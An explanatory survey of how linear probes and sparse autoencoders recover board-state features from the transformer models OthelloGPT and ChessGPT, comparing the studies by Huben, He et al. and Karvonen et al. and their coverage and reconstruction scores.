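# Sparse dictionary discovery of board-state features in Othello and chess models

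## Othello and chess models, linear probes and sparse autoencoders

OthelloGPT and ChessGPT are small transformers, neural networks of the kind behind chatbots, that learned to continue written records of board games. Neither was ever given a picture or description of a board, yet both represent the current position in their activations, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer. Anyone can work out the true position by replaying the moves, so the two models are convenient for testing methods of finding out what a network represents. One such method, sparse dictionary learning, breaks each activation into a few parts drawn from a large learned set, the dictionary, without using human labels. Much of what the dictionary should contain for a board game is known in advance, namely which piece stands on which square, whereas nobody can write such a list for a model of ordinary text.

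### The games and the two models

Othello uses an 8×8 board and discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Play starts with two discs of each colour on the four centre squares, and Black moves first. A player moves by placing a disc on an empty square so that an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of the opponent's discs lies between the new disc and another of the player's own. The player then flips every disc in that line. For example, if a white disc stands at one end of a row of three black ones, White can play at the other end and turn all three white. The World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* call this "outflanking", though most research papers use "flanking". A player who cannot flank any discs forfeits the turn. The game ends when neither side can move, and the side with more discs wins.

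Whether an Othello square is empty follows directly from the list of moves, because a square stays empty until someone plays there and stays occupied afterwards. A disc's colour is harder to determine, because a disc that Black placed on move 5 may have changed sides several times by move 40, and the only general way to know is to replay the game.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, built the standard OthelloGPT. It has 8 layers and 512-dimensional internal vectors. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. They trained it only to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves, so it could improve by learning which moves are legal but not by learning strategy. On games that were not in the training data, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for the same network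 before training. Memorization cannot explain this, because another copy, trained on data that excluded all games starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time on a test set that included those games.

Checking only the top prediction is a lenient test, though. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) sampled 1,000 whole games from the model's predictions, and 885 were legal from beginning to end.

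At each position in the move list OthelloGPT maintains a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds something to it, in two steps:

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attention}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}).$$

The attention step brings in information from earlier moves, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) step then transforms the vector at each position separately. The model's activation "after layer 6" usually means the residual stream at that depth, which is where researchers look for a representation of the board.

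ChessGPT comes from Karvonen (2024), *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*. It has the same design, with 8 layers and a width of 512, but was trained on 16 million games between people on the website Lichess. It reads a game as text ("1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 …"), one character at a time, with a vocabulary of 32 characters. Its moves are legal 99.6% of the time. Later papers sometimes give 99.8%, which is the figure for a 16-layer version that Karvonen trained on the same games. Memorisation is again an unlikely explanation, because in a sample of 100 games that the model played, every one no longer matched any game in the training data by the tenth turn.

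Human chess games reflect strategy and differences in skill as well as the rules. Karvonen found that a simple classifier on the 8-layer model's activations could tell strong players from weak ones with 88.6% accuracy, compared with 70.2% for the same classifier on an untrained network. Researchers can therefore look for strategic properties in ChessGPT that a model of random Othello games does not offer. ChessGPT is also harder to work with because the position is unclear halfway through writing a move such as "Nf3", so researchers have to choose the characters at which they compare the activations with the board.

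### What a linear probe can find

A linear probe is a classifier that someone trains, with labels, to read one chosen property from activations. To build a probe for the square c4, a researcher runs many games through OthelloGPT, stores the residual stream after some layer, replays each game to see what c4 really held, and fits three directions of 512 numbers, one for each possible answer. The probe scores an activation by its dot product with each direction, and the softmax function turns the three scores into probabilities:

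$$p_s(x) = \text{softmax}(W_s x), \qquad W_s \text{ of size } 3 \times 512.$$

*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) counts 64 × 3 = 192 directions for the whole board. A linear probe is too simple to replay an Othello game, so if it reads the colours correctly, the model must already have computed them from the moves.

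Li and colleagues labelled each square black, white or empty. The error rate of their linear probes never fell below 20%, close to the rate of about 27% for probes on an untrained network. A probe with a hidden layer, which can compute nonlinear functions, reduced the error to 1.7%. They concluded that the model represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network with different labels. They labeled each disc *mine* if it belonged to the player about to move and *yours* if it belonged to the opponent. They found that linear probes for mine, yours and empty classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with at most 75% for linear probes for black, white and empty.

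The gap arises because a disc's colour depends on the product of two signs. Let *m* be +1 for a disc of the player to move and −1 for one of the opponent's, and let *t* be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black exactly when *m* × *t* = +1. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of *m* and *t*, and no weighted sum of two signs reproduces their product. So if the residual stream holds *m* and *t* as separate directions, a linear probe for colour must fail while a nonlinear one succeeds. This would also explain the linear probe's 75% accuracy. In an average position roughly half the squares are empty, which a linear probe can detect, and guessing the colour of the rest gets about half of those right.

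The mine/yours encoding also suits this task naturally. As Nanda points out in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, one network predicts the moves of both sides. The flanking rule is the same for both once the discs are sorted by owner. A forfeited turn isn't recorded in the move list, so the same colour moves twice in a row. To label the discs correctly, Cao and colleagues replay each game to determine whose turn it is instead of counting odd and even moves.

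The same labels work for chess. Karvonen trained a 13-way probe for each square (six piece types for each side, plus blank), using separate sets of probes for White's and Black's moves. In the 8-layer model, probes on the best layer reached 99.1% accuracy.

A probe shows only that the information is present in the model's activations. Nanda and colleagues also tested whether OthelloGPT uses it. They pushed the residual stream along a probe direction to change a disc from "yours" to "mine", then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.72 errors per position without the push and 0.10 with it, which indicates that the model uses at least these directions to predict moves.

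The 75% result is a reason for caution in using probes as an answer key, because it turned out to reflect mainly the labels rather than the model. A probe can fail because the information is missing or because the researcher has divided it up differently from the network. A successful probe doesn't show what else the network represents. Nanda and colleagues later found directions for discs flipped by the latest move because they thought to look for them. The 192 directions also may not be the model's own units. Lee and colleagues matched their 99% accuracy with a probe that builds each direction from a part for the square and a part for the owner, using only 58% as many parameters.

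### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

A sparse autoencoder starts without a list of questions. The motive for it came from language models, where single neurons tend to respond to unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text alike. A common explanation is superposition: the network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction in the activation space, and it gets away with this because only a few properties are present at a time. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, put the assumption as an equation. Each activation is a sum

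$$x = \sum_j a_j g_j$$

in which the directions $g_j$ are unknown and almost all the coefficients $a_j$ are zero. The task is to recover the directions from a large pile of activations.

The autoencoder attempts this with one hidden layer. In the form that Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, use as their standard, an encoder computes the feature activations and a decoder rebuilds the input from them:

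$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d\, f(x) + b_d.$$

The encoder subtracts a fixed offset $b_d$, takes the dot product of the result with one row of $W_e$ for each feature, and adds a bias. A ReLU then replaces every negative number with zero, which allows most features to be exactly zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction, a column of $W_d$, by that feature's activation, sums the results, and adds $b_d$ back.

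In an invented example with two-number activations and three features, the feature directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with no offset. The encoder rows are (1, −1), (−2, 1) and (1, 1), with biases 0, 0 and −2. For the activation (3, 4), the encoder computes 3 − 4 = −1, −6 + 4 = −2 and 3 + 4 − 2 = 5, which ReLU turns into 0, 0 and 5. The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), a perfect reconstruction from a single feature. For the activation (4, 4), the encoder gives 0, 0 and 6 after ReLU, and the decoder returns (3.6, 4.8). This encoder does not find the exact reconstruction, 1 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8), and real reconstructions are approximate too.

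Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small, on average over many activations:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. Cunningham and colleagues, like most others, square it, but Karvonen and colleagues do not. The second term is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. In the example, (3, 4) also equals 3 × (1, 0) plus 4 × (0, 1). This two-feature version reconstructs it perfectly, as the one-feature version does, but its activations sum to 7 instead of 5, so the penalty favors the single feature. The directions must have length 1 for this to work. Otherwise, as Cunningham and colleagues explain, training could shrink the penalty without changing the reconstruction by making the directions longer and the activations smaller.

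The dictionary normally has many more features than the activation has dimensions. For the two game models, Karvonen and colleagues trained autoencoders with 4,096 and 8,192 features on residual-stream vectors of 512 numbers. Recovering thousands of coefficients from 512 numbers is feasible only if nearly all the coefficients are zero. Training does not label the features. Each feature is a direction plus a record of when it is active, and researchers still have to work out what, if anything, it represents.

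Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train transcoders, which have the same sparse hidden layer as sparse autoencoders but learn to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Unlike an autoencoder's features, which describe a state, a transcoder's features describe a step of computation.

A probe can fail if its list of properties or its labels are wrong, while an autoencoder can fail if activations are not sparse sums of directions. Bricken and colleagues cite the colour probes as an apparent counterexample to the idea that networks represent properties as directions, and the mine/yours labels as its resolution. Sparsity is more doubtful in Othello, because about half of the 64 squares hold a disc in the middle of a game. A dictionary with one feature for each fact of the type "my disc is on c4" would have around 30 of its 128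 board features active at once, but the method is meant for features that are rarely active. The loss also doesn't reward features for matching single squares, and a dictionary that describes the same positions with features that each cover several squares could have a smaller penalty.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that autoencoders are poor tools for acting on concepts someone can already name but good tools for finding concepts nobody had listed. The evidence from language models for the first claim is fairly strong. In 113 yes-or-no tasks on text, Kantamneni and colleagues found that classifiers on autoencoder features did no better than classifiers on the raw activations. This is unsurprising, because the features are computed from the activations and cannot contain more information than they do. By the same reasoning, we should not expect an autoencoder to beat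 a probe at reading squares. The board is useful because it shows how much of a known structure an unlabelled method can recover, and features that don't match the board state are candidates for discovery.

### Precision, recall and the other scores

To compare a feature with a property of the board, researchers treat the feature as a yes-or-no detector: active above some threshold, or not. Suppose that in 1,000 chess positions the player to move has a knight on f3 in 100, and that a feature is active in 80, of which 60 do have the knight. *Precision* is the share of the detector's alarms that are right, 60/80 = 0.75. *Recall* is the share of true cases it catches, 60/100 = 0.60. The *F1 score* is their harmonic mean,

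$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.60}{0.75 + 0.60} \approx 0.67,$$

and it is high only when both are high. Plain accuracy would be 94%, which sounds excellent until one notices that a feature that is never active would get 90%. Its F1 score would be zero.

Karvonen's square probes reached 75% accuracy even on an untrained chess network, but their F1 score for the opponent's bishops was 0.48, compared with 0.985 on the trained 8-layer model. Karvonen and colleagues later probed ChessGPT for tactical facts and got 0.68 for forks, where one piece attacks two valuable ones, and 0.67 for pins, where a piece cannot move without exposing its king. Given the history of the colour labels, it would be rash to conclude from these scores that the model does not represent forks or pins. It may represent them nonlinearly or in a way that these labels do not match.

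*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Calculating it does not require choosing a threshold. Cao and colleagues trained a linear probe to distinguish legal from illegal moves using OthelloGPT's activations, and it reached an AUROC of 0.94.

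AUROC does not depend on how rare the positive cases are, which matters a good deal for board features. Suppose 20 of 2,000 positions have some property, and a detector catches 18 of them but raises 99 false alarms among the other 1,980. Its AUROC is 0.925, but its precision is 18/117, about 0.15, and its F1 score is 0.26. The same feature can therefore count as a hit in a study that reports AUROC and as a miss in one that reports F1, so results on the two metrics cannot be compared directly.

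Two further measures describe a whole dictionary and require no labels. *L0* is the average number of features active on an input. *Loss recovered* measures how well the model still predicts moves when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the true activation:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H_* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}.$$

Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the intact model's prediction loss, $H_*$ is its loss with the reconstruction in place, and $H_0$ is its loss when zeros replace the activation. This scale makes reconstructions look good, because setting a middle layer's whole residual stream to zero drastically increases the loss and so makes the denominator large. With invented losses of 2.0, 2.2 and 6.0, a reconstruction that raises the model's loss by 10% still scores 0.95.

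A larger λ lowers L0 but usually worsens the reconstruction, so researchers train many autoencoders at different settings and compare them at similar L0. Neither measure uses the board state, so a dictionary could do well on both without a single feature that tracks a square. Karvonen and colleagues added coverage and board reconstruction, two scores that use the true position.

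## Looking for one dictionary feature per square

The simplest way to compare a dictionary with the true board is to list the facts that probes can read, such as "c4 is empty", and check whether each has a single feature that tracks it. Nobody has to interpret the features first. Robert Huben made this comparison in 2024 for a version of OthelloGPT. His dictionary had features that tracked only a few of the facts his probes could read.

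In an earlier attempt, *Studying the benefits and limitations of sparse auto-encoders for compositional reasoning tasks*, Girit and Rezaei (2023) did not use such a list. They trained autoencoders on Li and colleagues' model and looked at the positions where individual features were most active, but could not make sense of many of the features. They then tested whether layer 4 features mark where the last move was played or where the next move will be. Most features were active for last moves all over the board. The second guess worked better, as roughly a hundred or more features were active only when the next move fell in one or two small regions. For one of these features, the next move was in the same patch at the bottom of the board in 90% of the positions where the feature was active.

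Girit and Rezaei did not test whether features tracked the contents of squares, so their study gives no figure to compare with probe results. Their autoencoders had a much higher squared error when reconstructing OthelloGPT's activations than similar ones had with a small language model's (0.744 against 0.148 at layer 4). They took this as a sign that the method suits Othello less well, but the evidence is weak because squared error depends on the size of the activations, which can differ between models.

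### Huben's probes and dictionary

Huben did not have Li and colleagues' trained network, so he trained his own with the same 8 layers and width of 512. He trained it on 640,000 games instead of 20 million, and about 5% of its predicted moves were illegal, compared with 0.01% for the original.

He then trained linear probes on the residual stream after layer 6, using the mine, yours and empty labels of Nanda and colleagues. Like them, he got better accuracy by leaving out the beginning and end of each game, so he used only moves 4 to 55. His probes misclassified 10% of squares, compared with 0.4% for Nanda and colleagues' probes.

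To compare probes with features, Huben needed a separate yes-or-no detector for each of the three possible contents of a square. If the probe's directions for a square are $w_A$, $w_B$ and $w_C$, his detector for content A is

$$r_A = w_A - \tfrac{1}{2}(w_B + w_C).$$

He used this difference because $w_A$ alone is arbitrary. Adding the same vector to all three directions changes neither the softmax probabilities nor $r_A$.

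Of the 192 detectors, 180 had an AUROC above 0.9, which Huben adopted as his threshold for a good detector, a choice he called semi-arbitrary. The other 12 were for the four centre squares. Lee and colleagues point out that these squares are occupied from the start and can never be empty, so four of the 12 facts are never true. That left 180 facts for the autoencoder to find.

The autoencoder had 1,024 features and took activations from the same layer and the same range of moves. Its weights were tied, so each feature used the same direction to detect its input and to rebuild it. Huben trained it with four passes over 100,000 games. On average, about 122 features (12%) were active at once, and the reconstruction missed 17% of the variance in the activations. He thought 122 was acceptable because a dictionary with one feature for each square's content would need 64 active at once, plus any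 for other things.

### Nine matches

Nine features had an AUROC above 0.9, and all nine detected whether a square was empty. The best feature for an own or enemy disc reached 0.86, on a corner square. The best on any other square reached 0.828.

Huben noted that these are the easy cases, because neither requires keeping track of flips. A corner disc can never be flipped, so it belongs to whoever played it. No feature passed the threshold for the owner of a disc that can be flipped.

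Even an AUROC of 0.828 may not reflect any information about ownership. Suppose that in 1,000 positions a square is empty 500 times, "mine" 250 times and "yours" 250 times. A feature that is equally active whenever the square is occupied does not distinguish "mine" from "yours". But as a detector for "mine", it ranks each positive case above the 500 empty cases and level with the 250 "yours" cases. Ties count as half, so its AUROC is (500 + 125)/750, or 0.83.

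Huben ran into the same problem with legal moves. The network's task is to predict them, and a dictionary of 1,024 features has plenty of room for 60 legal-move detectors. Several features seemed to predict legality fairly well, but when Huben plotted their activations, some turned out to be detectors for empty squares. They scored well because a legal move always goes to an empty square and many empty squares are legal moves.

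He also trained the autoencoder ten times with different starting weights and a different order of training data. The matches kept appearing in the corners and the ring of 12 squares around the centre. In some runs a corner feature passed 0.9 for own or enemy discs, but no feature for any other square did. Huben suggested, but did not test, that the inner ring might stand out because players can move there from the start of the game and because those moves affect which others are legal.

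Some of the inner-ring features may only track the stage of the game, since squares near the centre tend to fill early. If a square always filled at a random point in the first 20 moves, a feature that tracked only the move number would score about 0.95 for "this square is empty" over moves 4 to 55. Huben looked at boards for one of the nine features and confirmed that it separated positions where its square was empty from those where it was filled. A stronger check would compare each match with a detector based only on the move number.

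Finally, for each of the 192 probe detectors, he found the feature whose direction had the highest cosine similarity to it, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The best matches were fairly close but not identical. Random directions in 512 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Cao and colleagues give their typical similarity as 0.035, and the best of 1,024 random directions would reach only about 0.14. Huben argued that a similarity of 0.6 is enough for a feature to be an almost perfect detector.

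However, some of the features closest to a probe direction were poor detectors of the board fact that the probe identifies. One of them responded to a whole run of same-coloured discs.

### Why the count rose to 33

Huben tried earlier layers and separate encoder and decoder weights, as other researchers had suggested, and the count rose from 9 to 33.

Most of the increase came from the choice of layer. With tied weights, layers 2 and 3 gave the best results, with up to 30 matches at layer 3. Separate encoder and decoder weights added a few more. They can help because feature directions overlap. A detector pointing along one feature's direction also responds to features with similar directions, but a separate encoder can point slightly away from those to avoid false positives.

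Both changes left the ring of 20 squares between the inner ring and the edge mostly unmatched. This ring accounts for 60 of the 180 facts. The tied autoencoder at layer 3 had one match there, and Huben reported that the untied version was still missing these squares.

The figure of 33 also slightly overstates how many facts the dictionary covered, because it counts features, and two features can match the same fact. Someone who later reran Huben's code at layer 3 found 35 matching features but only 29 different facts. The same person trained an autoencoder with no sparsity penalty, and its features matched only one fact, so the penalty does help to find board features.

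Layer 3 did better than layer 6, which is surprising because probes show the opposite trend. In *How GPT learns layer by layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained another OthelloGPT of the same size and found that linear probes became more accurate in later layers. Huben had chosen layer 6 because probes worked well there, but this turned out to be a poor guide to where single features would match squares.

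The poor quality of Huben's network may have affected the results, since 5% of its predictions were illegal and its probes were wrong on a tenth of squares. However, a second team had already trained autoencoders on layer 6 of Li and colleagues' original network, with various dictionary sizes and penalties. They told Huben that their results were extremely similar and that they no longer saw a need to write them up. Another experimenter who used the original network reported that single-square features were rare in late layers, where features more often covered several neighbouring squares. Single-square features were more common in the middle layers, and some were for squares outside the inner ring.

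These reports make it unlikely that the low count at layer 6 was simply due to a badly trained network. But they do not include counts or thresholds, so they cannot confirm the figures of 9 or 33.

### A study that found "all types" of features

*Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Ge and colleagues, 2024) reports the seemingly opposite result that dictionary learning found all the types of features that earlier work had found with probes.

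Their OthelloGPT was much smaller, with 6 layers, a width of 128 and 1.2 million parameters, but they trained it on about a billion games and its accuracy was 99.5%. They trained a separate dictionary of 1,024 features on the output of each attention step and each MLP step, rather than on the residual stream, so each dictionary describes what one step adds. Their main aim was to trace how features in one layer produce those in the next, and the catalogue of features was a by-product.

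The catalogue follows the order in which the network might work out a legal move:

| Where the features appear (layers numbered 0 to 5) | What they represent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and MLP in layer 0; also MLPs in layers 1 to 3 | The move just played, sometimes with the disc it flips | Move at a-4, flipping the disc above |
| From attention in layer 1 to the MLP in layer 4 | Own or enemy disc on a square | e-2 holds an own disc |
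| Attention in layer 5 | Empty square | c-3 is empty |
| MLP in layer 5 | Legal move | b-3 is legal |

The own and enemy features matter most here because Huben's first dictionary had no good match for them. The examples in He et al. include squares away from the corners.

Their claim is about types of facts, so it is compatible with 33 matches out of 180. A dictionary with one feature for an empty square, one for an own disc and one for an enemy disc would cover every type of square content but only 3 of the 180 facts. He and colleagues did not report how many squares had a feature of each type, and at least one of their board features, which they traced in detail, represented six squares at once.

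They also used a different standard to decide what a feature represents. For each feature, they took the 2,048 positions out of 1.2 million where it was most active and plotted what those positions had in common. One feature's top 2,048 positions all came immediately after a move at f-1, for example, so they labelled it "current move = f-1". This is good evidence that the fact holds when the feature is strongly active, but it doesn't show how often the fact holds when the feature is inactive. If e-2 holds an own disc in a quarter of positions, the 2,048 positions that support the label are less than 1% of the 300,000 where it is true.

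Huben's threshold required features to catch most cases as well. For a detector that is simply on or off, with recall $r$ and a false-alarm rate $f$ (the share of negative cases where it is on),

$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + r - f).$$

A feature that is never wrong when active has $f = 0$, so it needs a recall of at least 0.8 to reach an AUROC of 0.9. Suppose the dictionary has two features for "e-2 holds an own disc", each active in a different half of the positions where this is true and never active by mistake. Each has an AUROC of 0.75, so Huben's count would include neither, although together they detect the fact perfectly. The method of He et al. would probably give both the same label and count them as board features.

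The two studies therefore use very different standards. He and colleagues show that a dictionary can contain recognisable features for the contents of squares, while Huben shows that few squares in his network had a single feature that was enough to identify their contents.

### How far to trust the low count

The dictionaries were a weak point in both studies. Huben trained his on 52 positions from each of 100,000 games, in four passes, for a total of about 21 million activations. Cao and colleagues trained theirs on 300 million. One researcher who looked at Huben's plots thought the autoencoders were substantially undertrained and suggested using 10 or 100 times as much data. Huben's results support this, since the autoencoder he trained for four passes did better than the trend from his single-pass trials.

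He and colleagues got almost perfect reconstructions, but about 75% of the features in each dictionary were never active in a sample of 50,000 inputs. They suspected that their sparsity penalty was too weak. They also found that Othello features were active far more often than features in language models, and even more often as the board filled up.

Huben did not measure loss recovered either, so it is unclear whether the network could still predict legal moves from his reconstructions. If it could not, the autoencoder may have thrown away some of the ownership information, and the low count would reflect a bad reconstruction. Otherwise, the information was probably still there but spread over several features.

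The result also depends on a single threshold, which Du and colleagues set at 0.7, though lowering it would create other problems. For each of ten random seeds, they took the top 50 features that passed this threshold for the contents of some square, then counted how often each square appeared. Their maps highlight corners and edges in layer 1, and central squares and edges in layers 2 and 4. They interpret this as the network learning the shape of the board first and changes in the discs later.

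A threshold of 0.7 is too low to support that reading. If a square is equally likely to fill at any point in the game, a feature that tracked only the move number would score 0.83 for "empty" and 0.72 for "mine". Huben's threshold of 0.9 at least excludes such a feature for squares that fill at unpredictable times.

Better-trained dictionaries offer some evidence on whether more training solves the problem. Cao and colleagues compared eight autoencoder designs, each with 8,192 features, on Li and colleagues' original network. They used a layer where a linear probe gets 99.4% of squares right. For each fact, they took the F1 score of the best single feature, then averaged these scores. They followed Karvonen and colleagues' scoring method and likewise left out facts about empty squares, so none of Huben's original nine matches would have counted.

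The highest averages were near 0.5. The scoring code divides by all 192 facts although only 128 remain, so the maximum is 0.667, and 0.5 corresponds to an average F1 score of about 0.75. This is well below the probe's score and may not be far above what features could achieve without any information on ownership. For example, a feature that detects only whether a square is occupied has a recall of 1 and a precision of about 0.5 for "mine", which gives an F1 score of 0.67.

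## Scoring dictionaries against the true board

Huben's count left out facts that a dictionary's features detected only in combination. Karvonen and colleagues (NeurIPS 2024) measured both coverage, which depends on single features, and board reconstruction, which can use features in combination. Their best Othello results were 0.52 for coverage and 0.95 for board reconstruction.

They trained over 500 autoencoders for each game, each on 300 million activations from the residual stream after layer 6 of ChessGPT or Li and colleagues' OthelloGPT. They varied the strength of the sparsity penalty and tried two changes to the standard design: a gated encoder, and a penalty that changes shape during training (p-annealing). Scoring a finished dictionary took less than five minutes, and nobody had to interpret its features first.

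### The list of facts

A board-state property is a function that returns 1 if some fact is true of a position and 0 otherwise. For chess, Karvonen and colleagues defined 768, one for each combination of the 64 squares and the 12 kinds of piece (six for each side). For Othello they defined 128, one for an own disc and one for an enemy disc on each square. They did not score empty squares in either game.

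The researchers also wrote 140 strategic properties for chess. Twelve describe the whole position, such as whether the player to move is in check. The other 128 describe single squares, with one property for whether the opponent threatens the square and another for whether the player to move can legally move a piece there. The researchers drew on their own knowledge of chess and on earlier work on the chess program AlphaZero. They wrote no such list for Othello, because OthelloGPT learned from random games.

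ChessGPT's activations were compared with the board only at the full stop after each move number (as in "13."). White is always about to move at that point, so "mine" always means White's pieces, and labelling pieces by owner gives the same result as labelling them by colour.

### Coverage

To turn a feature into a yes-or-no detector, Karvonen and colleagues compare its activation with a fraction *t* of the highest value it reaches:

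$$\phi_{i,t}(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f_i(x) > t \cdot f_i^{\max} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

They tried ten values of *t*, from 0 to 0.9. For each property *g* in the list *G*, they took the highest F1 score that any feature reached, and coverage is the average of these scores:

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \max_{t}\, \max_{i}\, F_1(\phi_{i,t};\, g).$$

A dictionary scores 1 only if it has a perfect detector for every property. The formula uses the best threshold for each property, but the paper's text describes one threshold for the whole dictionary, which would give the same score or a lower one.

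The threshold matters because many features are more precise when they are strongly active. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, a blog post about the study, Karvonen gives an example from one chess dictionary. When feature 172 is active at all, there is a 98% chance that a white knight is on f3 but only a 79% chance that a black bishop is on g4. When the feature's activation is above half its maximum, the chance of the bishop rises to 98%. The best thresholds for whole dictionaries were usually low, at 0, 10% or 20% of the maximum.

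### Board reconstruction

Board reconstruction instead assumes that a good feature may represent a pattern of several pieces. As Karvonen explains in the post, chess experts remember realistic positions much better than random arrangements of pieces, which suggests that they store patterns rather than single squares. If a model does the same, a feature might be active only for one pattern. It would then reliably indicate that each piece in the pattern is present, but it would miss every position where the same piece is part of a different pattern.

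The method therefore looks for features with high precision and ignores their recall. On 1,000 games, Karvonen and colleagues listed, for each feature, every property that it detects with a precision of at least 0.95. At a threshold of 50%, feature 172 would go on the list for both the knight on f3 and the bishop on g4. They then took 1,000 other games and predicted each property from the features on its list:

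$$P_g(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \phi_{i,t}(x) = 1 \text{ for any feature } i \text{ listed for } g \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The score is the F1 of the predicted board against the true one, averaged over positions in these test games. Separate games are necessary because, with thousands of features and 768 properties, some features will look precise by luck.

Suppose that a white knight is on f3 in 100 of 1,000 positions. Feature A is active in 50 of these, feature B is active in the other 50, and neither is ever active elsewhere. Each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 score is

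$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.5}{1 + 0.5} \approx 0.67,$$

and this is what the property contributes to coverage. For reconstruction, both features are on the list for "white knight on f3" and one of them is active every time the knight is there, so they recover this fact perfectly.

Coverage can also be high when reconstruction is poor. A feature that is active in all 100 positions with a knight on f3 and in 10 others has a precision of 0.91 and an F1 score of 0.95, so its coverage score is close to the maximum. But its precision is below the required 0.95, and if no other feature meets that threshold, the reconstruction will miss every knight on f3.

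Karvonen calls the 0.95 cutoff arbitrary and warns that other ways of rebuilding the board may lead to "qualitatively different results". Under this rule, false alarms can add up. Suppose ten features are all active in the same 95 positions where a fact is true, and each is also active in five positions where it is false, with no overlap between the features' false positions. Each feature has a precision of 0.95, but together they raise 50 false alarms for 95 correct ones, a precision of 0.66.

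### Results for trained and untrained networks

Karvonen and colleagues compared the dictionaries with linear probes on the same activations and with dictionaries trained on copies of the two networks with random weights. The table gives the best score for each.

| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
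| Dictionary, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Together, the features of the best dictionaries capture most of the board, but a typical fact about the board has no single feature that detects it well. Scores are low when the networks have random weights, which shows that the reconstruction depends on something the networks learned. The probes still do better on both measures, and Karvonen and colleagues take this as a sign that the dictionaries lose some information.

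The untrained Othello network's reconstruction score of 0.08 is about what the last move alone would produce. Even a random network retains information about the token it has just read, and the disc on that square nearly always belongs to the opponent of the player about to move. A feature for that token would therefore identify one disc with high precision. On a board with *n* discs, identifying one correctly and missing the rest gives an F1 score of 2/(*n* + 1), which averages 0.083 over the positions after moves 1 to 59.

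Coverage also needs a baseline, because a feature that is active in every position still scores above zero. Its recall is 1, and its precision is the share of positions where the property is true. In Othello, the typical property is true about a quarter of the time, so the always-active feature gets an F1 score of about 0.4. At most 32 of the 768 chess properties can be true at once, so in chess the same feature would average no more than 0.08. This difference in baselines is a good reason not to compare coverage between the two games.

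If the Othello coverage in the table was divided by 192, as Cao and colleagues' scores were, the always-active feature would score 0.27 instead of 0.4, which is exactly the score with random weights. The trained network's 0.52 would then correspond to an average F1 score of 0.78, not far above the 0.67 for a feature that detects only whether a square is occupied.

### Why reconstruction is higher than coverage

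Karvonen and colleagues attribute the gap between the two scores to features for configurations of pieces, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3. Their conference slides include another example, a feature that is precise for a black queen on d5 and a white pawn on d4. Such a feature helps to rebuild two squares, but it detects either piece poorly because it misses the piece whenever the other one is absent.

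The two scores also weight rare properties differently, which probably explains part of the gap in chess. Coverage counts every property equally, while reconstruction counts the pieces that appear. Suppose a dictionary perfectly detects one property that is true in 500 positions and never detects another that is true in 5. Its coverage of the two is 0.5, although it misses only 5 of 505 pieces. Many of the 768 chess properties, such as a black queen on a1, are rare in human games. Othello discs are spread more evenly over the 128 properties, so the gap there must come mainly from features that each detect a property in only some of the positions where it is true.

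Configuration features also make a high chess reconstruction score harder to interpret. A feature that recognised one common opening could be precise for twenty pieces at once without representing any of them separately. It could still raise the score on new test games, because people often play the same openings. Reconstruction scores by move number would help to show whether this happens, since few games still follow a known line by move 20. The Othello score of 0.95 is less open to this objection because the games are random and soon diverge from one another.

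Nobody knows how high coverage should be. Karvonen writes in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* that a dictionary that represents the model faithfully might have coverage well below 1, because the model itself may not use one direction per piece and square. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives this some support. It reports that a newer design, which learns nested dictionaries of increasing size, reaches peak scores similar to those of four other designs on both chess measures. If the training method were the limit, at least one of the five designs would probably score clearly higher than the others.

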